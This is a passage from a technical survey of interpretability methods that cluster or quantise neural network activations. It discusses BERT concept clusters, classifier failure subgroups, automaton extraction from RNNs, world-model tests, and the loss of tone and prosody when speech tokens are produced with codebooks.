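| K-means, 3 clusters | Bright red; bright blue; both dim lights | Red against blue, for dim lights |
| K-means, 2 clusters, after dividing the second number by 10 | Bright red; the other three | Red against blue, for dim lights; bright against dim, for blue lights |
| Ward's method, 2 clusters | One bright light; the other three | Red against blue, for dim lights; bright against dim, for one colour |
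| Cosine distance, 2 clusters | Both reds; both blues | Bright against dim |

With two clusters, grouping by colour gives a total squared distance of 9, and grouping by brightness gives 17. With three, the smallest total is 1, which comes from grouping the two dim lights together. The third cluster therefore merges dim red with dim blue, which were separate with two clusters, so adding clusters doesn't simply reveal finer distinctions.

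Ward's method merges the dim lights first because they are the closest pair, and it can't undo that later. Cosine distance doesn't depend on the length of an activation, so the two reds are at distance 0 and no number of clusters can meaningfully separate them. The layer gives all four lights different activations, so every merger in the table comes from the clustering method.

K-means also has trouble with properties that aren't linear. With two clusters, the boundary is the flat surface halfway between their centres, so k-means can't find any grouping that a linear probe couldn't. K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance from points to their cluster centres. For the four coloured shapes with representation (c, s), this total is 4 when they are grouped by colour or by shape, and 8 when matches are separated from mismatches. Rescaling the coordinates can change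 whether colour or shape gives the lower total, but separating matches from mismatches never gives the lowest.

Prior knowledge can help with choices such as the number of clusters. When clustering recovered the original CIFAR-10 classes from networks trained on merged labels, the researchers already knew that each label contained two classes. An auditor looking for unknown distinctions doesn't know how many clusters to ask for.

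### Groups of words in a language model

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered a language model's activations to find out how it groups words, without first choosing categories such as "noun" or "verb". They took 250,000 sentences from news articles and excluded grammatical words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times, leaving about 210,000 word occurrences. A larger sample would have been difficult because Ward's method, their clustering algorithm, needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 activations.

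They divided each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters. Two standard methods for choosing the number of clusters gave unreliable results, so they picked a number that avoided both very large clusters and many tiny ones. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and found a meaningful relation between the words in 243 of them (87%). The annotators also judged that 142 of 187 clusters would still form a meaningful group if merged with their neighbour in the hierarchy. Dividing the activations into fewer than 1,000 clusters would therefore also have produced many meaningful groups.

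Some clusters reflected distinctions that standard categories miss. For example, BERT's activations separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money, although both are grammatically numbers. Only 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, which required at least 90% of a cluster's members to share it. Dalvi and colleagues also used existing categories to compare layers, and found that lower layers mostly grouped words by form and higher layers by meaning.

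One cluster contained words for female relatives, such as "Moms" and "Granny", and for jobs, such as "Nanny" and "housekeeper". It even included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that didn't mention anyone's gender. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT associates these jobs with women. This is plausible, but the words also relate to home and family, which could be why they clustered. Checking whether "butler" or "grandfather" falls in the same cluster would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the cluster doesn't show that BERT has lost the difference between a housekeeper and a grandmother, which a probe might detect easily.

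*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the same procedure to explain a model's classifications. It also clusters the activations of a special token that represents the whole sentence, so a cluster can contain words, sentences or both. A mixed cluster shows which words have activations close to those of a given sentence.

### Finding groups on which a classifier fails

A single label often covers several different kinds of case, and a classifier can do well on average while failing on one of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this hidden stratification. It studied a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had one.

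The network scored 0.87 overall, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.94 on lungs with a drain but only 0.77 on those without one, which are untreated and more dangerous. A radiologist found this by looking through the network's mistakes.

The researchers then tested whether k-means could have found the problem. They clustered the activations just before the output probabilities for all test images with the same true label, using two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they found the two large clusters whose error rates differed most. They then chose the pair whose centres were farthest apart. They also tried this method on a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, where the abnormal images included metal hardware and degenerative joint disease.

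| Subgroup | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs with a drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Abnormal bones or joints with hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal joints with degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

The method separated lungs with and without drains well. It failed on the bone and joint images, although the network did much better on hardware (0.98) than on degenerative disease (0.76). This doesn't show that the network merged hardware with degenerative disease, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tuned the clustering only roughly. A different number of clusters or a different layer might have separated them.

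A difference in error rates between two clusters is not strong evidence of a meaningful subgroup either. Activations this close to the output largely determine the prediction, so clustering them will tend to separate right answers from wrong ones whatever the images show. The lung clusters were informative because they also differed in how often drains appeared, which the classifier had no label for. To notice that difference, someone had to look at the images or already have labels for the drains.

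*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures in medical imaging don't always correlate with the information developers have about patients and scans, and that training methods meant to protect the worst-off group typically assume the groups are already known. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) addresses the same problem of making classifiers reliable on fine subclasses when their labels are coarse.

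Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that clustering a classifier's activations can miss the causes of its failures. Training teaches a network to ignore differences that seem irrelevant, such as how a scanner processes an image. If such a difference makes the network fail, the activations may barely reflect it. They therefore clustered the images by how much fine and coarse detail each contains, not by the network's activations.

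The network's performance varied more between these clusters than between random groups, in some cases nearly twice as much. Some of the random groups matched the clusters in size and in their mix of healthy and sick patients. Clustering by only the shape of the detail profiles separated good from bad performance best, while clustering by ordinary distance, which also depends on the profiles' overall strength, did little better than random grouping. These results show that failures can follow properties of the image signal, but they don't by themselves show that clusters of activations would have missed the same failures.

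Some recent methods cluster the activations of a separate model. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe one for image classifiers, which works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on test images and record which ones it gets wrong.
2. Run the same images through a version of CLIP.
3. Subtract the average CLIP activation for each class, so that what remains reflects the surroundings more than the main object.
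4. Compress the results to ten dimensions and cluster them.
5. Show ten images from each cluster to another AI model and ask it to describe what they have in common.

The method picked out photographs of dogs to which the researchers had added disturbances such as artificial rain or blur. It grouped images of military vehicles by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different clusters overlapped. Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method could speed up testing but can't yet replace human inspection.

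The clusters in this method show which images CLIP represents as similar, which may not be the ones the classifier represents as similar. If a classifier fails on dogs that face left and CLIP barely separates them from dogs that face right, the failures will be spread over several clusters and may go unnoticed. The researchers chose their settings by how compact and well separated the clusters were on the dog photographs, but compact clusters may not be the ones that explain errors.

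### When the right groups are known

Clusters of words or X-rays are hard to judge because nobody knows the correct groups. For some artificial tasks, a theorem specifies them. A regular language is a set of strings that can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The machine reads a string one symbol at a time, moves to its next state after each symbol, and accepts the string if the machine ends in one of certain states.

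Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, gives the standard rule for when two strings w and v are equivalent in a language L:

w ≡ v if, for every continuation z, wz is in L exactly when vz is in L

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular if and only if this rule sorts all strings into finitely many classes. The smallest automaton for the language then has one state for each class.

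For example, take the language of all strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. It has four classes.

| Number of a's | Number of b's | Examples | Shortest continuation that gives a valid string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | aa, abab | None needed |
| Odd | Even | a, bab | a |
| Even | Odd | b, aab | b |
| Odd | Odd | ab, ba | ab or ba |

The strings "a" and "b" are both invalid, but appending "a" makes only the first valid. A network that gives them the same representation must therefore misclassify either "aa" or "ba". But it can safely merge "a" with "bab", because no continuation requires different answers for the two.

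Recurrent neural networks suit this test because, like automata, they read one symbol at a time. After each symbol, they update a list of numbers called the state vector, which is the only way earlier symbols can affect later outputs. Marzouk describes a long-standing hypothesis that the state vectors form clusters when such a network learns a regular language. If the clusters match the states of an automaton, a researcher can extract the automaton from the network.

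*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) compared two ways of doing this on the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven regular languages over the letters a and b. The networks had state vectors of 100 numbers and reached 100% accuracy on strings longer than any in training.

The first method uses k-means to sort the state vectors for many strings and their prefixes into 20 clusters, each of which becomes a state of the automaton. A majority vote of the vectors in a cluster decides whether the state accepts, and another vote decides which state follows each letter.

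State merging starts from a tree with a separate state for every prefix of every sample string. This tree reproduces the network's answers on the sample, but it can't accept valid strings outside the sample. The method then merges two states if the network gives the same answer for both and the cosine similarity of their state vectors is above 0.99. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings outside the sample. With either method, a final step removes redundant states without changing which strings the automaton accepts.

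Both methods found the correct automaton for the first six languages. The seventh contains strings made of a block of b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, where any block may be empty. For this language, the automaton from state merging agreed with the network on 99.6% of test strings on average and was entirely correct in three of five runs. The one from k-means agreed on only 57%, and its smallest version had a single state. A network that classifies these strings correctly must keep apart histories that need different answers later, so k-means merged them, not the network.

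State merging can also combine states that should stay separate. For the language of repeated "ab", lowering the similarity threshold to 0.5 produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string. With a threshold of 0.99, the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, which the final step reduced to two. The network had thus kept apart some histories that it could safely have merged.

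Merrill and Tsilivis chose a threshold as strict as 0.99 because long training tends to push each number in a state vector towards +1 or −1. Two vectors of 100 such numbers that differ in only one place have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the threshold keeps them apart. This reasoning applies to few other clustering problems, because activations in most networks don't settle on a small set of values.

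The researchers also found that networks kept merging states after they stopped making mistakes. With more training, the number of states before the final step tended to fall for the first six languages, although it sometimes rose sharply for a while. For the sixth language, networks trained for 2 and for 20 passes through the data were equally accurate, but the researchers could extract the correct automaton from far fewer strings after the longer training. So accuracy alone doesn't show how far a network has merged the histories that belong together.

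### Testing the groups through behaviour

The same theorem can test a model without looking at its activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model that predicts sequences allows the right continuations after each history. The paper uses a version of Connect Four to show why checking only the next step isn't enough. The board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players keep dropping discs until it is full. A model that picks a column at random encodes nothing about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal, because columns are rarely full. Two different boards may allow the same moves until hundreds more have been played.

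The researchers therefore use longer continuations in two tests:

- **Compression:** two histories lead to the same state. The model passes if it allows the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** two histories lead to different states. Recall is the share of the continuations that truly separate the states, in the sense of being valid after only one of them, that the model also allows after only one. Precision is the share of the continuations separating the two histories in the model that truly separate the states.

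A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold (1% in the main tests). The researchers can't try every continuation, so in the compression test they sample 30 complete ones from the model after one history and check whether the model also allows them after the other. If it doesn't allow even one of them, that counts as a failure.

Three transformers were trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. One learned from the shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

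| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Linear probe for the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with changed lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of its turns. But the street map they reconstructed from that model's routes contained streets with impossible directions. A map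 made from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's, looked much more like Manhattan.

The first two models may have scored low because their training data contained only efficient routes. They may give a legal but wasteful turn less than 1% probability, and the test would then count that turn as forbidden. This explanation doesn't apply to the model trained on random walks, whose data included all kinds of legal turns. That model passed the compression test every time when continuations were one step long but only half the time when they were longer.

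Models trained on Othello showed a similar contrast. One trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and one trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98, although the two had scored about equally on next-move tests and probes. Championship players avoid bad moves, so the objection about unlikely but legal steps applies here too. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed a valid game 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the other model.

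They also gave language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. This means that when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it usually judged some continuation differently depending on which set it had been given. The eight models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

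These tests all measure behaviour, so they support only limited conclusions about activations. If a model fails the compression test, its activations after the two histories must differ somewhere, because identical activations would lead to identical predictions. The model is using a difference it should ignore. If it fails to distinguish two states, its activations may still contain the difference, as with the wrong answers about similar photographs. A model can also pass the compression test when its activations after the two histories are quite different, as long as the difference has no effect on the continuations.

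### What a model groups together when it learns something new

In a later study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test which inputs a model treats alike when it learns a new task. They call their method an inductive bias probe, although it is not a probe of activations. For Othello, it works as follows:

1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1, so that all move sequences leading to the same board have the same label.
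2. Train the model further on 100 labelled examples.
3. Record which labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of random labels.

If the model groups sequences by the board they lead to, it should always make the same prediction for two sequences with the same board, and its predictions for two sequences with different boards should agree only by chance. The researchers measured this with two scores, one for respecting states and one for distinguishing them, where 1 is perfect. They compared networks that had first learned to predict Othello moves with untrained networks of the same design.

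| Network | Respecting states, untrained | Respecting states, trained on Othello | Distinguishing states, untrained | Distinguishing states, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

LSTMs are a kind of recurrent network, and the Mamba models are a newer design that also carries a state from step to step. Training on Othello made all of the five networks except the transformer more likely to treat sequences with the same board alike. But it also made all five more likely to treat different boards alike.

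Vafa and colleagues found that all the networks were more likely to wrongly merge different boards, giving them the same prediction, if the boards had the same legal next moves. When they trained a model to draw the board, the boards it drew were often wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. This fits the networks' task, because predicting legal next moves requires separating two boards only if their legal next moves differ, whereas the Myhill–Nerode rule separates them if any continuation differs.

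A model of planetary orbits predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but it failed in a less orderly way when the researchers trained it further on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. It then made similar predictions for very different systems and different predictions for very similar ones. When they trained it to predict gravitational forces, the formula that best fitted its answers changed from one sample of solar systems to the next and was never Newton's law.

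These results are compatible with the success of linear probes at reading Othello boards. A probe searches for directions that encode the board, while a network learning from 100 examples may rely on whichever directions make them easiest to fit. Like the compression and distinction tests, the inductive bias probe requires someone to propose the correct states in advance. Vafa and colleagues had to think of the possibility that networks group boards by their legal moves before they could test it, and they leave a method for discovering such groupings automatically to future work.

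## What does replacing activations with a codebook show?

A codebook is a list of vectors, called codes. Using one means replacing each activation with a code or the sum of a few codes, whereas clustering groups activations without changing them. K-means gives a simple codebook when each activation is replaced with the centre of its cluster. The replacement erases every difference between inputs with the same code. An auditor can list the inputs that share a code, and can run the rest of the network on the codes to see what changes. But the replacement also merges inputs that the network kept apart, so the auditor has to find out which mergers the network had already made.

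### How vector quantisation works

Replacing vectors with codes is called vector quantisation. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) use a typical version to group a language model's activations. An encoder adjusts each activation h to give a vector z. The quantiser replaces z with a code, and a decoder tries to reconstruct h from that code.

The quantiser computes the squared distance ‖z − e‖² from z to every code e and replaces z with the nearest one. Suppose the codes are (2, 0) and (0, 2) and z is (1.5, 0.4). The squared distances are 0.41 and 4.81, so z becomes (2, 0).

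This choice gets in the way of training. A tiny change to z almost never changes which code is nearest, so the gradient through the choice is zero and gives the encoder no direction in which to improve. The straight-through estimator avoids this by using the code in the forward computation but treating the quantiser as if it had passed z on unchanged when it computes gradients. In the example, the encoder receives the gradient for (2, 0) as if it belonged to (1.5, 0.4). This approximation is better when z is close to its code, and a second term in the loss keeps it close:

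loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β ‖z − sg(e)‖²

Here ĥ is the decoder's reconstruction of h. The second term, the commitment loss, moves z towards the code without moving the code, because sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the code as a constant. Yu and colleagues set the weight of this term, β, to 0.25.

The codes move by a running average instead. For each code, the method stores a count n of the vectors assigned to it and their sum m, and updates both after every batch:

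n ← 0.99 n + 0.01 × (number of vectors assigned in this batch)

m ← 0.99 m + 0.01 × (sum of those vectors)

The new code is m / n. For example, a one-dimensional code with n = 10 and m = 20 is at 2. If the next batch has ten values assigned to that code, and they average 3, n stays at 10, m becomes 20.1, and the code moves to 2.01.

A code that is never the nearest one to any vector gets no vectors and can stay unused for the whole of training. This matters to an auditor because unused codes make a codebook coarser than its size suggests. To keep codes in use, Yu and colleagues start with codes that lie far apart, count how long each has gone unused, and move long-unused codes to the vectors that the codebook currently fits worst.

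### Describing a network or changing it

Researchers use codebooks in two ways that support different conclusions. They can fit a codebook to a trained network without changing it. The codes then only describe the activations, and any merger may come from the codebook rather than the network. They can also insert the codebook into the network and train the network to compute through it. Later layers then receive the codes, so a merger affects what the network can do, but the result is a different network from the original.

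*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) applies the second approach to transformers. Its quantiser compares an activation with every code by cosine similarity, picks the k most similar codes, and replaces the activation with their sum. Like clustering by cosine distance, it would give the bright and dim red lights of the previous section identical representations, however many codes there were.

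Each attention head gets its own codebook, and each feed-forward layer can have one too. The codes severely limit how much information these parts can pass on. An activation of 1,024 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 16,384 bits, while one code chosen from 10,000 conveys at most 14 bits, and eight convey at most 91.

Tamkin and colleagues add the codebooks to a trained network and fine-tune it on its original task of predicting the next token. An extra loss term moves the codes towards the activations. They stop this term from moving the activations towards the codes, because that damaged the network.

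### A test with known states

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether the codes correspond to anything real by training small transformers on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine moves to one of ten others with equal probability. Each transformer reads the state numbers digit by digit, so it has to combine two digits to identify a state before it can predict the next one. The table shows how often the states the transformers generated were valid successors. A randomly chosen state would be valid 10% of the time.

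| Where the codebooks are | Codes per activation (k) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward layers | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward layers | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward layers | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and feed-forward layers | 128 | 95.8% |

The network lost almost nothing when only its attention heads had codebooks, but its feed-forward layers could still pass on continuous values. When both parts had to use a single code, more than a third of the transitions were invalid.

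The success of the attention codebooks also depended on fine-tuning the network. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the network and trained only the codes, valid transitions fell from 96.4% to 58.5%. Training the codes only to reconstruct the activations gave 43.4%. The researchers did not tune these versions thoroughly, but the gap suggests that the original network relied on differences that the codes discarded, and that fine-tuning trained it to work without them.

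They then looked at which inputs activated each code in the network with one code per activation in both parts. In the last three feed-forward layers, many codes activated only on the second digit of one particular state. For example, one code in the third layer activated on the 0 of state 40. Others activated on a particular digit after a particular state. There were 686 such combinations, too many for each to have its own neuron in a layer of 128. As detectors of single states, the codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall.

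Swapping codes showed that the network used them to predict the next digit. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the codes for the current state with those for another state. When they did this in all the feed-forward layers, the predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state, averaged over 500 random swaps. Swapping the codes in just one of these layers, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence about the network they tested, but that network produced a valid transition only 63.7% of the time, so its codes may not resemble how the original network represented states.

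In later layers, different states increasingly shared a code, and states that shared one had more similar predictions for the next digit than random pairs did. Some of these mergers would be harmless. For example, if state 59 is the only successor starting with 5 for both state 40 and state 74, the sequences 40-5 and 74-5 have exactly the same continuations. Such cases must be common, because there are 1,000 possible transitions and 686 combinations of state and digit, so more than half of the combinations have only one successor. But merging states whose predictions are merely similar causes errors, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

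### What the codes cost in language models

Codebooks also reduce accuracy in models of ordinary text. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. It predicted 50.5% of tokens correctly without codebooks and 46.7% with eight codes per attention head. A model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks also scored about 46.7%, so adding codebooks reduced accuracy roughly as much as using a model with three-fifths fewer parameters.

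Many of the codes had recognisable meanings, such as months, or names that begin with B. To test whether some codes controlled the topic, the researchers activated them at every token while the model wrote. The share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when they replaced one of the eight codes in each relevant attention head, and to 95% when they replaced all eight. This shows that the codes affect the output, but not whether the model still separates football from rugby.

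Two words that share a code at one position may still differ in the codes around them, so the shared code doesn't show that the model has lost the distinction. In a model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting could activate on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" next to it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention.

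### Codebooks fitted to finished models

More recent methods leave the language model unchanged. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) fits 400 codes that help predict a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's, for example layer 12 from layer 8. Each transformer layer adds to a running total, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, and a codebook that spans several layers should describe this shared information only once.

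They tested whether the codes reflected more than the identity of each word. RoBERTa, a text model, had learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The word "entertainment" received one code in a negative review and another in a positive review. Of the words given the first code, 91% came from negative reviews, and of those given the second, 97% came from positive reviews. Across all the models and datasets, between 28% and 76% of content words had different main codes for different labels.

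Garg and colleagues summarise this with label purity, the share of a code's words that come from its most common label. RoBERTa's label purity was 0.69 on film reviews and 0.65 on toxic comments, against 0.50 for random assignment, and 0.35 on news with four categories, against 0.25. If many codes have few words, the excess over chance is smaller than these figures suggest, because a code with three randomly assigned words has an expected purity of 0.75 when there are two equally common labels.

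The decoder uses both the codes and the lower layer's continuous activations, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the codes kept a distinction.

To test whether the codes matter to the classification, Garg and colleagues took the code of the most influential word in each text and removed its direction from the vector for the whole text. They then gave the result to a probe trained on the unaltered vectors. With RoBERTa on film reviews, the probe's accuracy fell from about 88% to 6%. Positive and negative reviews were still distinguishable, since there are only two labels and reversing the probe's answers would make 94% of them correct. The removal had moved most reviews to the wrong side of the probe's boundary. Measured by the fall in accuracy, the cross-layer codebook had the largest effect in only five of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and hierarchical clustering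 had the largest in three.

The later method by Yu and colleagues works on a single layer and is mainly meant to handle more data than clustering can. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 activations and failed on larger sets. For 500,000 activations, k-means needed 17.5 gigabytes and the codebook needed 2.5, although the codebook took nine minutes and k-means took seven. The codebook method processes the data in small batches, so its memory use barely grows as the dataset gets larger.

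Yu and colleagues also measured how much a model's confidence changed after they removed a code's direction. The codebook produced the largest change in six of the nine combinations in their main comparison. The methods differed little for RoBERTa on news articles, where the changes were 0.726 for the codebook, 0.722 for hierarchical clustering and 0.718 for k-means. They differed proportionally more for a Llama model on film reviews, where the changes were 0.060, 0.041 and 0.023. Three language models acting as judges ranked the codebook's groups as the best match for the model's answer in eight of twelve combinations.

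These tests favour groups that correlate with the model's answer, so a code could score well while merging praise for the acting with praise for the music. But the examples show some finer distinctions. In a Qwen model sorting news into four categories, baseball players and football clubs had separate codes, although both belong under sport.

### Tone in speech

Speech offers a clearer way to find out whether the network or the codebook merged a distinction. Developers often turn recordings into a sequence of tokens so that a language model can process speech like text. A network trained on unlabelled speech produces an activation about 50 times a second, and k-means replaces each one with the number of its cluster. These numbers are the codes, and the language model receives them as tokens in place of the activations.

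In many languages, pitch distinguishes words. The Mandarin syllable "ma" can mean mother, hemp, horse or scold, depending on its tone. In *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?*, Osakuade and King (2024) tested whether tone survives the conversion in Mandarin and in Yoruba, a West African language with three tones. For each language they used HuBERT, a network trained only on English, and a second network trained on that language. They sorted activations from the ninth layer into 200 clusters.

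They then trained classifiers to identify the vowel or its tone from three inputs: the sequence of activations during the vowel, the average of those activations, and the sequence of tokens. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Language and network | Property | Activations | Average activation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, HuBERT | Vowel | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
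| Mandarin, HuBERT | Tone | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Mandarin, MandarinHuBERT | Vowel | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Mandarin, MandarinHuBERT | Tone | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Yoruba, HuBERT | Vowel | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Yoruba, HuBERT | Tone | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Yoruba, XLS-R | Vowel | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Yoruba, XLS-R | Tone | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The activations and the tokens come from the same layer of the same network, and both sequences were classified with the same type of classifier, so k-means probably caused the large drop in the last column. Weak classifiers are unlikely to explain it, because even a linear classifier given one average activation per vowel identified tone much better than the classifier given the whole token sequence.

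Osakuade and King conclude that replacing activations with codebook tokens loses more information about tone than about vowel identity. The Mandarin results support this, with tone scores falling by 0.26 and 0.30 and vowel scores by only 0.18 and 0.13. In Yoruba, however, tone and vowel scores fell by similar amounts, and the tokens lost a great deal of information about both.

Adding clusters apparently wouldn't solve the problem, since Osakuade and King report that using 1,000 clusters made little difference. K-means places its centres where the activations vary most, so if tone accounts for only a small part of that variation, the extra clusters can capture other differences instead.

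### Pitch, loudness and emotion

Tone is one use of prosody, the pitch, loudness and timing of speech. In *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) altered the pitch or loudness of English recordings and counted how many tokens changed. Where a token stayed the same, the alteration was lost completely at that moment in the recording.

With a codebook of 100 k-means clusters fitted to HuBERT's tenth layer, raising the pitch of one word by 15% changed only 5.9% of its tokens. With 2,000 clusters, it changed 9.4%. Fitting the clusters to emotional speech instead of neutral reading increased these figures to 7.1% and 11.0%. The network was the same, so the data used to fit the codebook affected which differences disappeared. Using emotional speech also made the tokens vary more between speakers, so it did not isolate prosody.

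K-means did not cause every loss in the benchmark. Making one word louder changed the tokens of HuBERT and two other networks, but making the whole recording louder by the same factor barely changed them. Onda and colleagues attribute this to steps inside the networks that rescale their values. One of the three, data2vec, also rescales the recording before its first layer. Better clustering couldn't recover any loudness information that this rescaling removed.

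More clusters usually made the tokens more sensitive. In data2vec's last layer, however, the higher pitch changed 13.1% of tokens with 100 clusters and 11.6% with 2,000. A changed token also doesn't prove that anyone could detect the rise in pitch from the tokens, since the changes might follow no consistent pattern. The researchers leave the question of what can be extracted from the tokens to future work.

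Onda, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Phonological Tokenizer*, trained a codebook to keep prosody. They used a version of k-means whose centres can learn by gradient descent, and combined two losses:

loss = 0.9 × (error in transcribing the words) + 0.1 × (error in reconstructing the sound)

The first term favours tokens that identify words, and the second favours tokens that also preserve how the speaker said them. The part that reconstructs the sound gets a separate description of the speaker's voice, so the tokens can encode less about it.

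Using ordinary k-means tokens from the same original network, WavLM, a classifier identified the emotion in 41.7% of recordings. The new tokens raised this to 51.7%, with the same number of clusters (2,000) and tokens per second. The recordings used the same sentences for every emotion, so the classifier could not infer the emotion from the words. But the new tokens also raised the share of words transcribed wrongly, from 4.3% to 4.6% on clear speech and from 7.1% to 8.5% on harder recordings. Speaker identification accuracy rose only from 27.7% to 29.5%.

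Two codebooks of the same size can thus keep quite different distinctions, depending on how they were trained. However, the training that produced the gain also changed WavLM, so part of the gain may come from the network rather than from better-placed centres. In a language model built on the tokens, the ordinary ones did better on one test, which measured whether the emotion stays consistent within a recording (80.5 against 67.5).

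### Testing a codebook for lost distinctions

These studies suggest three checks for whether a codebook or the network merged a distinction. We can illustrate them with the four lights from the previous section, whose activations are (4, 0) for bright red, (1, 0) for dim red, (0, 4) for bright blue and (0, 1) for dim blue. The table shows how well the best reader can identify colour and brightness after k-means replaces the activations with 2, 3 or 4 codes. The last column assumes that the rest of the network outputs the colour, giving the correct one a probability of 1 for the original activations, and red and blue equal probabilities halfway between them.

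| Representation | Colour | Brightness | Rise in the network's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 100% | 100% | – |
| 2 codes | 100% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 3 codes | 75% | 100% | 0.5 bits |
| 4 codes | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

The first check is to compare what a reader can recover before and after quantisation. If colour is readable from the activations but not from the codes, the codebook merged the colours. If it is readable from neither, the network may have lost it, or the reader may be too weak. The comparison is fair only if both readers have similar abilities. For example, if each of the four coloured shapes gets its own code, and a linear reader receives the code as four on-off inputs, it can identify every match. No linear reader can do this from (c, s). The codes contain no more information than the activations, but they put it in a form that is easier for a linear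 reader to use.

The second check is to vary the number of codes, because more codes don't always preserve more, as the table shows for colour. The auditor also needs to count the codes in use. When Garg and colleagues increased their codebook from 400 codes to 1,200, the effective number of codes, which accounts for uneven use, rose only from 139 to 185. If a distinction stays lost as the effective number grows, a codebook trained with a different objective may still recover it.

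For the third check, the auditor runs the original network on the codes and measures how much its loss rises. The network has to stay frozen, because fine-tuning can train it to work without the information the codes discard. In the table, using two codes merges bright lights with dim ones without raising the loss, since the network names only colours. Using three raises the loss because it merges the dim red light with the dim blue one. Osakuade and King made the first comparison and report briefly on the second, but they did not run the speech networks on the quantised activations, so their results show that the networks encode tone but don't show whether they use it.

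An average loss can also hide a merger that matters only occasionally. If a distinction affects one token in 1,000 and losing it raises the loss on that token by 3 bits, the average rises by just 0.003 bits. A useful test set therefore contains only inputs where the two sides of the distinction require different outputs. For tone, these would be recordings where only the pitch shows whether the speaker said "mother" or "horse".

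## What do sparse autoencoders merge or leave out?

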